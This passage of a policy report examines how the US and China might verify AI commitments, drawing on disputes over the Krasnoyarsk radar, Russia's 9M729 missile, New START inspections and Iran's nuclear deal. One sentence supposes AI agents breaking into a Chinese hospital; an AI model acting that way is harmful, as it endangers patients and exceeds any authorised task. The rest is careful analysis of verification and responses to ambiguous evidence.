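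The agencies also state that the copying was "likely with Chinese government awareness", without publishing their grounds. This could be true even if the state had no part in the copying, because Chinese officials could have learned of the allegations from the American companies' public complaints. To show that the state directed the copying, the agencies would need evidence such as orders, funding or the use of government networks.

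The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation baseless, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique, accused American companies of using it extensively on Chinese models, and objected to American user agreements that exclude whole regions. It didn't specifically deny that the six companies had trained on American models' answers. The two governments therefore disagree at least as much about whether the practice is wrong as about whether it happened.

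The ministry's comparison is only partly fair, because many Chinese models are open-weight, while the American developers' terms restrict copying and exclude China. But it does explain why Chinese officials might know about distillation and do nothing. If the government regards the practice as legitimate, it has no reason to stop it, and its inaction would be open policy rather than quiet tolerance of a breach.

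A future agreement could make the question answerable. The Straits Times points out that the two countries would have to agree on what counts as improper distillation and on how to gather and confirm evidence of it. An American company could then give the Chinese government details of a suspected campaign, and its response would be far better evidence of the state's role than the word "likely". For now, the dispute hasn't ended cooperation. The ministry threatened countermeasures but repeated that China was willing to talk about AI, and the two presidents agreed on the incident channel later that month.

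### What governments don't know about their own companies

A government can't warn a rival about an incident that its own companies have kept to themselves. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other.

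Lee and Hedlin found that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled. The White House Accord commits companies to finding and fixing problems but doesn't require them to tell regulators. CAISI has an annual budget of about $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI. A June executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but this is voluntary and mostly concerns hacking.

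The Chinese government has far more power over its companies, and its internet regulator has recently required safety testing and protections against loss of control. But the government still lacks a central body with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to demand access. Oversight is divided among several ministries, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't inspect a company's records. The government is aware of the problem, since officials have visited Chinese developers to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

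The Asia Society calls this mismatch the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. It partly blames the gap for the failure of earlier talks on AI between American and Chinese officials, held in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and security staff ran those talks without the institutions that understood or controlled frontier models, and the channel didn't survive the change of American president. The new channel could have the same weakness. Just before the November summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

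This ignorance makes silence hard to interpret. In an invented example, an honest government passes on 90% of the serious incidents it hears about, and a selective one passes on only half. A rival initially thinks the two types are equally likely, then independently discovers a serious incident that it received no warning about.

| Chance that the government hears of the incident | Chance of silence if it is honest | Chance of silence if it is selective | Rival's confidence that it is honest, after silence |
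|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 80% | 44% |
| 95% | 14.5% | 52.5% | 22% |

A government's silence is strong evidence of concealment if its companies report almost everything to it, but barely changes a rival's opinion if they report little. A mandatory reporting law would therefore both supply the channel with information and remove a government's best excuse for not using it. A secretive government may avoid passing such a law partly for this reason.

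The three explanations apply to the United States as well. If OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese hospital and no warning came, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the American government had hidden the incident or hadn't known about it. They could reasonably believe it hadn't known. But if Congress and the president keep rejecting reporting rules for years, Van Diepen's argument about Chinese missile exports will apply to the American government too.

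### What each side keeps off the table

The American government wants to discuss incidents and testing, but not its technological lead. Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American developers needed to stay ahead. Donald Trump told the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The government also won't negotiate the chip controls as a safety measure, although China considers them the main obstacle to its developers.

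China wants talks on equal terms and objects to safety measures that would stop it catching up. It treats distillation as a commercial matter, and in September its foreign ministry dismissed the American claims as smears. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that distillation and the use of AI in weapons could come up at later meetings, once the two governments trusted each other more. AI-enabled hacking threatens both countries, but it is a difficult subject because both have reason to protect their own hacking operations.

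Refusing to discuss a subject isn't a breach, and a verifier should record it separately from broken promises. But a refusal limits how much the verifier can infer from good conduct on other subjects. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China agreed. Two governments that hold that view could answer every call on the incident channel and still accept no limits on the models their companies build.

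## Nuclear treaties that were kept in part

The United States spent decades checking whether the Soviet Union, and later Russia, was keeping to treaties that limited both sides' nuclear weapons. In three well-documented disputes, American officials accused the other side of breaking part of a treaty while it claimed to respect all of it, or at least the main limits. These breaches were narrower than the Soviet biological weapons programme, which broke its treaty's central promise on a huge scale. People argued as much about whether the nuclear breaches mattered as about whether they had happened.

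### A Soviet radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might think it could start a nuclear war and survive, so both sides agreed to stay vulnerable. To guide its interceptors, a nationwide defence would need large radars, which take years to build. The treaty therefore restricted where each country could put new ones. Article VI(b), quoted in a document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward".

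An outward-facing radar on the border can detect incoming missiles, but it covers little of the airspace over the country behind it, and an attacker can easily destroy it. A radar deep inland, pointed across the country, can track warheads towards their targets, which would help in shooting them down.

In 1983 American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar under construction deep inside Siberia, with its antenna facing north-east across Soviet territory. Satellites, along with other sensors and intercepts, are the "national technical means" that a state uses to check another state's compliance without that state's help. They worked well here because the radar, which the Soviet foreign minister later compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, was too large to hide.

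But the radar's legality depended on its purpose, which a photograph couldn't establish. The treaty's rule about the periphery applied to early-warning radars but not to radars that track objects in space. Soviet officials said Krasnoyarsk was for space tracking and scientific research, and later handed it to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, as the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.

The Soviets also accused the United States of breaking the same treaty. A Soviet paper in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* cited a new American radar at Thule in Greenland, outside American territory. The Soviet government made a similar complaint about a station in England. The United States was modernising older stations at both sites, so the dispute was partly about whether a modernised radar counts as a new one.

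American officials called the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation, but experts disagreed about its military value. Robert Jastrow, an American space scientist, described it as the most serious breach since 1972, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press cutting in the CIA's files. The CIA's own analysts were much less alarmed. They concluded in a June 1986 report that the radar would close the last gap in the Soviet early-warning system, and that the Soviet Union had put it so far inland to save money and be near transport. The government declassified the report only in 2000, according to the National Security Archive, so the public argued about the radar without it.

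The CIA's explanation strengthened the case that the radar violated the treaty but weakened the case that it mattered militarily. Article VI(b) prohibited early-warning radars that were far inland and faced inward. But such a radar would have warned Soviet leaders of an attack and done little to help them stop it.

### What Soviet officials knew

In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet arms control official, wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward. He also wrote that the Americans were disputing the "numerous explanations" about space tracking. The National Security Archive has published the note.

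In August 1988 Viktor Karpov, the head of arms control at the Soviet foreign ministry, had a private lunch with William Burns, an American negotiator. According to Burns's account in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Karpov said his government recognised that the radar was in the wrong place and would remove everything except its space-tracking functions. In public the Soviet position had barely changed. The two countries' meeting in Geneva ended with the Soviet side refusing to dismantle the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The United States said it might declare a material breach, one serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend or end a treaty.

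The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament in October 1989 that the radar was an "open violation" of the treaty. He suggested that the leadership had needed time to understand that the radar was in the wrong place, but Katayev's note shows that at least one official had understood this almost three years earlier.

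Michael Ruhle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, concluded that steady pressure works if governments ignore denials and counter-accusations. American pressure probably helped. The United States had said new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until the Soviet Union demolished the radar, and Shevardnadze told parliament that dismantling it would make one possible. But Ruhle gives too little weight to the change in the Soviet Union. Gorbachev badly wanted that agreement, and the same pressure might have failed against a leader who didn't.

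### The 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having, making or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and either country could test those from a fixed launcher on land.

According to the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Russia used this exception to develop a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. It first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Someone who saw only one set of tests might have thought the missile was legal. By combining the two, Russia developed a missile it could fire from a vehicle at targets beyond the limit. Russia was also testing permitted missiles at the same site, and American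 officials thought it was counting on those tests as cover.

The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 but revealed very little. *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, noted that outsiders couldn't tell when a test had first exceeded the limit or whether the intelligence agencies had disagreed. Even the missile's identity was unclear. In June 2017 the US Air Force's intelligence centre published a report that seemed to identify it as a ground-launched version of a known naval missile. Kristensen's *NASIC Removes Russian INF-Violating Missile From Report* noted that the centre then quietly replaced the report with one that left that version out.

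American officials confirmed the name 9M729 only in late 2017 and explained the two sets of tests in November 2018, according to The Diplomat (2018). Donald Trump had already decided to leave the treaty by then, so the public got the best account of the evidence only after the decision it was supposed to justify.

Russia had received far more detail in private. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), American officials had given it the designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Russia could no longer claim not to know which missile the Americans meant, but it could still deny the violation, and nobody without access to the intelligence could prove it wrong.

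In January 2019 the Russian armed forces said at a public briefing that the missile's range was 480 kilometres, slightly less than that of an older, permitted missile. The commander of Russia's missile and artillery forces also said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014, apart from intercontinental ones, had stayed under the treaty limit. This contradicted the American account. Pavel Podvig, the analyst behind the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), argued that the United States now had to say exactly where Russia was wrong. To do that, it might have had to publish the dates and distances of particular flights, which could have shown Russia what American sensors can detect.

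Russia in turn accused the United States of violating the INF Treaty with its armed drones, the target missiles it used in missile-defence tests and its land-based Mk 41 launchers. The United States didn't hide any of this equipment, so these disputes were mostly about definitions, such as whether an armed drone is a kind of cruise missile, and better treaty wording could have settled them. The 9M729 dispute was a factual one about how far a missile had flown, and better wording would not have revealed that.

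The treaty ended in August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a land-based missile that the treaty would have banned, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The timing suggests that American officials were not eager to save the treaty. It doesn't show that the United States had been cheating, because the treaty banned flight tests and production but not design work.

*The Moratorium That Was None* acknowledges that outsiders still can't confirm the American test data from unclassified sources. The EurAsian Times' *Decoding 9M729, The Missile That Killed INF Treaty* says Russia has since used the missile against Ukraine. If investigators could match wreckage to a launcher more than 500 kilometres away, that would be public evidence of the missile's range, though not of what Russia tested before 2019.

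Russia probably broke the treaty. The Obama and Trump administrations both concluded that it had, and they gave Russia details it could easily have used to embarrass them if they were wrong. But both administrations relied on the same intelligence agencies, whose errors over Iraq are a reason not to be certain.

### New START without inspections

The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each country could make 18 inspections a year. By February 2023, they had carried out 328 inspections and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal review.

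The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains that the host country declared how many warheads were on each missile at the base, and inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this on up to ten missiles a year. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles, ten random checks would have had about a 40% chance of finding at least one. Discovery would have been very embarrassing, and the State Department thought this risk helped to deter false declarations.

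The United States and Russia stopped inspections under the New START treaty in March 2020 because of Covid-19. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia exempted all of its sites. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia stopped sending data but promised to respect the limits on weapons.

Russia first argued that American sanctions had closed airspace to its inspectors and made visas hard to get, so only the Americans could have carried out inspections. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, Russia presented this as a matter of equality between the parties. The United States replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming, and that the treaty's exemptions were for particular problems at particular sites. When Russia suspended the treaty, it added that American support for Ukraine had fundamentally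 changed the circumstances in which it had signed, and accused the United States of exceeding the treaty's weapons limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and began to withhold its own data, but said it was still respecting the limits.

American satellites could still count Russian missiles, launchers and bombers fairly well, according to *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), a paper from the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts. The satellites couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried. Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads in September 2022, one below the limit, so two more would have put it in breach.

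### How American confidence changed

| Period | What the State Department concluded about Russia's warheads |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Probably under the limit at the end of the year; any earlier excess was not militarily significant |
| First half of 2023 | No significant activity above the limits, but confidence would fall if Russia kept withholding data |
| All of 2023 | Probably did not exceed the limit |
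| 2024 | No large-scale activity above the limits, with high confidence, but a small excess was possible for part of the year |

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the first of these findings, Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* the second, and the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* the third. The last comes directly from the State Department's report. The finding for the whole of 2023 sounds firmer than the one for 2022, so the department's confidence didn't fall steadily. But by the end of 2024, Russia's last declaration was more than two years old, and the department would no longer say that Russia had probably stayed within the limit.

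Inspection data lose value as they age. Suppose inspectors confirm that a country is complying, and each month after that there is a 1% chance that it starts to exceed the limit unnoticed. After *m* months, the verifier's confidence is 0.99^*m*, which is 89% after one year and 79% after two. The monthly chance depends on the size of the violation. A country could add a few warheads to a few missiles without being noticed, but adding hundreds would take months of work at many bases and be harder to hide. The State Department could therefore be highly confident that there was no large excess but unsure about a small one.

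The State Department also kept its findings separate. It said outright that Russia had broken the rules on inspections, data and meetings, but described the warhead count only as a "serious compliance concern". It added that even full inspections would not have removed all doubt about the exact number.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank, dismissed the department's reassurance about the limits as "wishful thinking" and called the treaty's verification rules the weakest since 1979. The criticism is fair for small violations, because ten checks a year could easily miss a modest excess. But it gives much less reason to doubt the finding that Russia had made no large increase. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, national technical means revealed even the possible small excess in 2024.

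### After New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a legal cap on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government gave no formal answer before the treaty expired. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported that his government wanted a new agreement to include China, which refused.

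A week later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did, according to CBS News. *State Department Official* reported that an American official, Christopher Yeaw, knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to do this, by his own account. Russia's promise is conditional, and nobody inspects whether Russia keeps it. If Russia went above 1,550 warheads, it would break no treaty, and it could claim that the United States had gone first. The two countries no longer send each other the data that would show whether such a claim was false.

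The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and could quickly load hundreds more weapons onto bombers. If Russia and the United States both loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the federation thinks this is highly unlikely. In May 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still described a Russian increase of hundreds of warheads as theoretically possible.

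On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the statement also set no timetable and that Putin said it would not force countries to comply. Xi didn't repeat China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts, which was a small sign of movement.

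### Was a rule broken, and did it matter?

| Dispute | Did the accused country break a rule? | Did this change the balance of power? |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes, by its own admission | Very little, if the CIA was right about its purpose |
| 9M729 missile | Probably, but the evidence is secret | Somewhat, because Russia gained mobile missiles that could threaten Europe |
| New START inspections and data | Yes, according to the United States; Russia says its suspension was lawful | Not directly, but the United States became less able to notice a later change |
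| New START warhead limit | Unknown; possibly by a small number for a short time | No, according to the United States |

Knowing whether an act broke a treaty often does little to show whether it was dangerous. In a November 1988 paper quoted by the Office of the Historian, American officials called the Krasnoyarsk radar "a significant violation of a central element" of the treaty. The article it broke was central because radar sites gave early warning that a country was building a nationwide defence. But this radar was probably not part of such a defence. An official would have been wrong to conclude that the radar was dangerous because it was illegal, or that it was legal because it had little military value.

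The military effect of the 9M729 is harder to judge. Russia already had cruise missiles on ships and submarines, which the INF Treaty allowed, so the new missile didn't give it a wholly new ability. But mobile launchers on land are cheaper than ships and easier to hide, and the United States said Russia had deployed several battalions of them. The biggest effect may have been political, since the dispute ended a treaty that had limited both sides.

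Russia's refusal of inspections did not enlarge its arsenal, but it removed the best way to find out whether the arsenal was growing. A verifier should treat a broken inspection rule as more serious than its immediate effect suggests, without assuming that the party that broke it has started to cheat. Russia had political reasons to end inspections, and American evidence suggests that it did not greatly increase its warheads over the next two years.

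### What carries over to AI

The legal argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar could easily recur with data centres. The radar was legal if it was for tracking satellites but illegal if it was for early warning. An agreement might likewise allow a data centre to run AI models but not to train them, and satellite photographs would show the same building either way.

One solution is to base the rule on something visible. New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry, so nobody had to look inside the bomber. Negotiators of an AI agreement could count every cluster above a certain size as a training cluster, whatever its owner says it is for. Such a rule is less accurate. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers, far more than the treaty counted.

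Data about AI will also go out of date, and much faster than data about warheads. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 about two months after it released GLM-5.2, so a careful test of one model may soon be of little use for judging what the company is offering. If the monthly chance of an unnoticed change is 5% instead of 1%, confidence falls to 54% after a year. An AI agreement would need data much more often than New START, which required exchanges twice a year.

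In both arms control and AI, outsiders can't check an accusation that rests on secret evidence. The American agencies that accused six Chinese companies of copying models didn't publish the records behind the claim, just as they had not published the missile data. Some American findings on arms control appear only in secret annexes, according to the State Department (2023). Even if the accuser gives the other government precise details in private, allies and the public will still have to take the accuser's word, so a government that may need their support should decide early what it can reveal.

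AI verification could also collapse over an unrelated dispute. Russia linked New START to the war in Ukraine, and China stopped nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. A dispute over chip exports could likewise end AI inspections, even if every developer were complying.

### What doesn't carry over

Inspectors can count missiles, and the closest equivalent for AI is chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of AI training. But counting chips is a less reliable way to measure capability, because developers keep finding ways to train better models on the same chips, while a software update can't greatly increase the number of warheads a missile can carry. It is also much easier to prove that a missile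 has been destroyed. New START set out procedures for eliminating a missile so that it no longer counted toward the treaty's limits, but a developer that deletes a dangerous model can't prove that it has kept no copy.

Nuclear arsenals also change slowly. The United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983 and argued about it with the Soviet Union until the Soviets conceded in 1989. The delay did little harm because a radar takes years to build and one radar can't defend a country. An AI developer could train, use and replace several models in six years.

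All three treaties were between two governments that owned the weapons they promised to limit, but most frontier models belong to private companies that work in several countries. Nuclear limits are also now harder for two governments to settle alone, because the United States wants any limits to include China, and China says its arsenal is too small for it to join. Countries with smaller AI industries could make the same argument as China, and a limit that only the United States and China accepted would give developers elsewhere a chance to catch up.

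The United States and China also have much less experience to build on. Shih and colleagues draw on lessons from past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify about AI. But China has never been party to an agreement limiting strategic nuclear arms, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. American and Chinese inspectors would start without the hundreds of visits to each other's bases that American and Russian inspectors made before their arrangement broke down.

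## What to do when the evidence is ambiguous

A government that catches a rival breaking an agreement still has to decide what to do about it. In *After Detection – What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that detection alone doesn't deter a violator, who has more reason to fear the other side's response.

The decision is harder when the government isn't sure whether a developer has broken a commitment. A power meter may have recorded a secret training run or a harmless batch job, and a whistleblower may be right, mistaken or lying.

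### Ignoring a doubt and punishing one

Responding wrongly to ambiguous evidence of a breach can end an agreement. A government that ignores the evidence may encourage a real violator to go further, and it gives critics at home a reason to call the agreement worthless. But if it punishes a party that was complying, that party may decide that compliance isn't worth it.

The right response therefore depends on how confident the verifier is. Suppose the verifier's government loses 10 units if it ignores a real breach, and 30 if it punishes an innocent party, because the agreement collapses. It loses 2 if it runs an investigation that settles the question. The average loss from each response is as follows.

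| Confidence that a breach happened | Ignore it | Punish it | Investigate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 27 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

With these numbers, investigating first is the choice with the lowest expected loss whenever the verifier's confidence is between 20% and about 93%. The example assumes that the investigation always finds the truth in time to matter, but an investigator who can't enter a foreign data centre may find it too late or not at all.

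### Responses short of an accusation

Baker and colleagues list several responses to an inconclusive finding, from mild to severe. The mildest is to ask the other party for an explanation. This takes almost no effort and may clear up a misunderstanding, but it also gives a violator time to prepare a cover story.

If the explanation doesn't satisfy the verifier, the verifier can investigate the suspicious site or team more closely than it could investigate everyone. Concentrating random checks on one place makes them far more likely to find a problem there. If one record in 20 at a suspicious data centre is false, 60 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they remeasure all the nuclear material at a plant. Remeasuring is slow and expensive, which gives the operator a good reason to keep its records in order.

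The verifier can also ask for tests that reveal more. A routine test might output only whether the developer passed. In an investigation, the developer could allow longer outputs or let more people read its confidential declarations, beginning with its own employees. Eventually, the verifier might read the developer's code. Each step could expose trade secrets, so a rival might invent doubts to learn those secrets. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which findings justify which tests.

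In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. That would stop any violation on those machines but not on a hidden cluster, and the economic cost would be high.

The last option is a partial penalty, meant for a party that tries to hide one large violation among many small, doubtful ones. Suppose the fine for a proven breach is $100 million, and a verifier who is 40% confident that a breach occurred charges $40 million. Ten such findings would cost the developer $400 million, even if the verifier proved none of them. But an innocent developer with the 2.4 false alarms a year calculated earlier would pay $96 million a year. Partial penalties are therefore fairer if they apply only after an investigation has failed to clear the developer.

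Any of these steps can fail if the other party refuses to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Even if the original question stayed unanswered, the verifier would then have a clear breach to respond to, as the United States did when Russia refused inspections under New START.

### How the Standing Consultative Commission handled doubts

In December 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a permanent body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to deal with questions about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a temporary freeze on missile launchers. Its charter covered compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Each country sent a commissioner and advisers, who met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. The commission couldn't rule that either country had broken an agreement, so it could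 settle a question only if both governments accepted the answer.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department account of the compliance cases. In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of a new design at several missile bases. Silos for additional missiles would have broken the SALT I freeze. Soviet officials said the silos were protected launch-control posts. After gathering more intelligence, the Americans concluded that this was true, and they closed the case in early 1977.

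In another case, suspicious Soviet activity stopped shortly after the Americans raised it, but without an admission. During 1973 and 1974 a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking long-range missiles in flight, which might have been a first step towards a banned missile defence. Soviet officials denied testing the radar for missile defence and said that the treaty didn't limit using such radars for safety or measurement at test ranges.

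The commission also agreed on a remedy for a clear breach. The Soviet Union could put missiles on new submarines only if it dismantled older launchers, and in early 1976 it was late in dismantling 41 of them. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans brought it up. They promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more of the new submarines begin sea trials before then, and they kept both promises. The remedy worked well because it withheld the benefit the Soviet Union was supposed to earn by dismantling the launchers.

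Soviet officials also complained that large shelters over American missile silos hid the silos from their satellites. The United States was using the shelters to protect the silos from the weather during building work. It denied breaking the agreement, but it cut the size of the shelters by almost half and stopped using them in 1979.

Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the senators that privacy had made these exchanges possible, because the two sides could discuss a doubt without outsiders immediately concluding that there had been a violation. He advised raising each doubt as soon as the facts were clear, because delay creates suspicion and might tempt the other side to test American resolve. He also thought it a mistake to make settling one question depend on settling another.

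American officials and a former commissioner gave this favourable account when the Carter administration wanted the Senate to approve a new arms treaty, so they had a reason to present the commission as a success. But the account also includes American concessions and cases that the commission didn't settle.

One of those cases was the SS-19, a Soviet missile much larger than the one it replaced. The freeze barred the Soviet Union from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the two sides had never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States had announced a definition on the last day of negotiations, and the Soviet Union had not accepted it. The commission could do little with a rule that only one side recognised, so the two sides took the question to the negotiations for the next treaty, which distinguished light missiles from heavy ones by weight.

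The commission also failed when a government didn't want to give way. It never resolved the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which ended only after Soviet policy changed under Gorbachev. Privacy was also hard to maintain. Before a special session in early 1975, American publications ran articles about supposed Soviet violations, and Soviet officials complained about the leaks.

The planned US-China incident channel has no announced role in settling doubts about compliance. The two governments could give it that role without waiting for new monitoring hardware, but they would have to work much faster than the commission, which spent more than three years on the silos.

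### The Iran nuclear deal: a small overrun

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked whether Iran was keeping to the limits.

One limit was on heavy water, which some reactors need and which can help a country produce plutonium for weapons. The deal put Iran's needs at 130 tonnes and required Iran to make any excess "available for export". The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) records that inspectors measured 130.0 tonnes on 25 October 2016. On 2 November the agency's director general raised the matter with the head of Iran's nuclear organisation. Six days later the stock was 130.1 tonnes. Iran then told the agency it was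 preparing to send 5 tonnes abroad.

Iran exceeded the 130-tonne limit by less than 0.1%, or a little over two days' production at its plant's full capacity. It was still keeping to its limits on enriched uranium and on the centrifuges used to make it. Iran's envoy questioned whether 130 tonnes was a strict limit, according to Space Daily's *UN watchdog chides Iran on nuclear deal*.

Critics saw no excuse for the overrun. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report* noted that Iran kept producing heavy water for two weeks after reaching the cap, despite a warning. Iran could easily have diluted the excess by pouring it into a river. Murphy (2016) reported in *U.N. Watchdog Says Iran Is Endangering Support for Nuclear Deal* that this was the second overrun that year, but Iran hadn't concealed it and had proposed a remedy.

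The critics were right that Iran had been careless or was willing to test a soft limit. But the extra 100 kilograms of heavy water made no practical difference to Iran's ability to build a bomb. The IAEA publicly rebuked Iran, which shipped 11 tonnes abroad later that month. Restoring sanctions would have given up the far more important limits on uranium to punish a breach that Iran could correct within weeks.

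### Breaches meant for bargaining

In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping its main limits. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits in steps about 60 days apart. Before each step, its leaders announced it and demanded that the European parties make up for Iran's lost oil sales and banking links.

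In July 2019 Iran exceeded the nuclear deal's 300-kilogram cap on enriched uranium and its 3.67% limit on enrichment. Over the next six months it dropped the limits on centrifuge research, resumed enrichment at an underground site and said it would no longer restrict its number of centrifuges. Inspectors remained in the country and measured the changes. Iran argued that the deal allowed it to stop meeting its commitments once sanctions returned. The European governments disagreed with that argument, but nobody doubted that Iran had exceeded the limits.

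Iran's first breaches were mainly bargaining. A government rushing to build a bomb in secret would not have announced its plans or let inspectors watch. Outsiders could check whether Iran gave notice, said what it wanted in return, let inspectors see the results and chose steps it could undo.

| Iran's action | Did it give notice? | Could inspectors measure it? | Could Iran undo it? | Most likely purpose |
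|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water overruns, 2016 | No, but it didn't hide them | Yes | Yes, by exporting the excess | Carelessness, or testing a soft limit |
| Exceeding the uranium limits, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by exporting or diluting the uranium | Bargaining |
| Work on advanced centrifuges, from 2019 | Yes | Yes | Only partly, because its engineers kept what they had learned | Bargaining, with a lasting technical gain |
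| Enrichment to 20% and then 60%, 2021 | Yes | Yes, but with less access from February | The uranium, but not the experience | Bargaining, while moving closer to a bomb |
| Ending extra inspections, February 2021 | Yes | No | It could readmit inspectors, but not restore the missing records | Pressure, and possibly concealment |

The later steps were harder to interpret. Iran still offered to reverse them in return for sanctions relief, so the steps could have been bargaining moves. But uranium enriched to 60% is close to weapons grade, and the loss of inspections made a secret programme harder to rule out. A breach meant as a bargaining move can still be dangerous, because the bargain may fail. It would also be a mistake, though, to assume that an open breach must be part of a secret weapons plan.

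The Iran nuclear deal's strongest penalty was all or nothing. If a party complained to the UN Security Council of a significant breach, all the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters could not block the sanctions.

Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but didn't trigger this penalty until 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites and shortly before the power to use it expired. The UN sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

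The European governments had good reason to hesitate, because restoring every sanction would have destroyed what was left of the deal. But their delay gave Iran years to enrich more uranium. If the deal had included smaller penalties that matched particular breaches, they could have responded earlier without abandoning the deal. An earlier response might not have changed the outcome, since no European penalty or reward could make up for the American withdrawal.

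### Finding a breach in time to respond

Verification is "effective" if it would reveal a significant breach early enough for the verifier to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Paul Nitze, a senior American arms negotiator, explained the standard in roughly these terms to the Senate in 1988. The standard allows for some small breaches going undetected.

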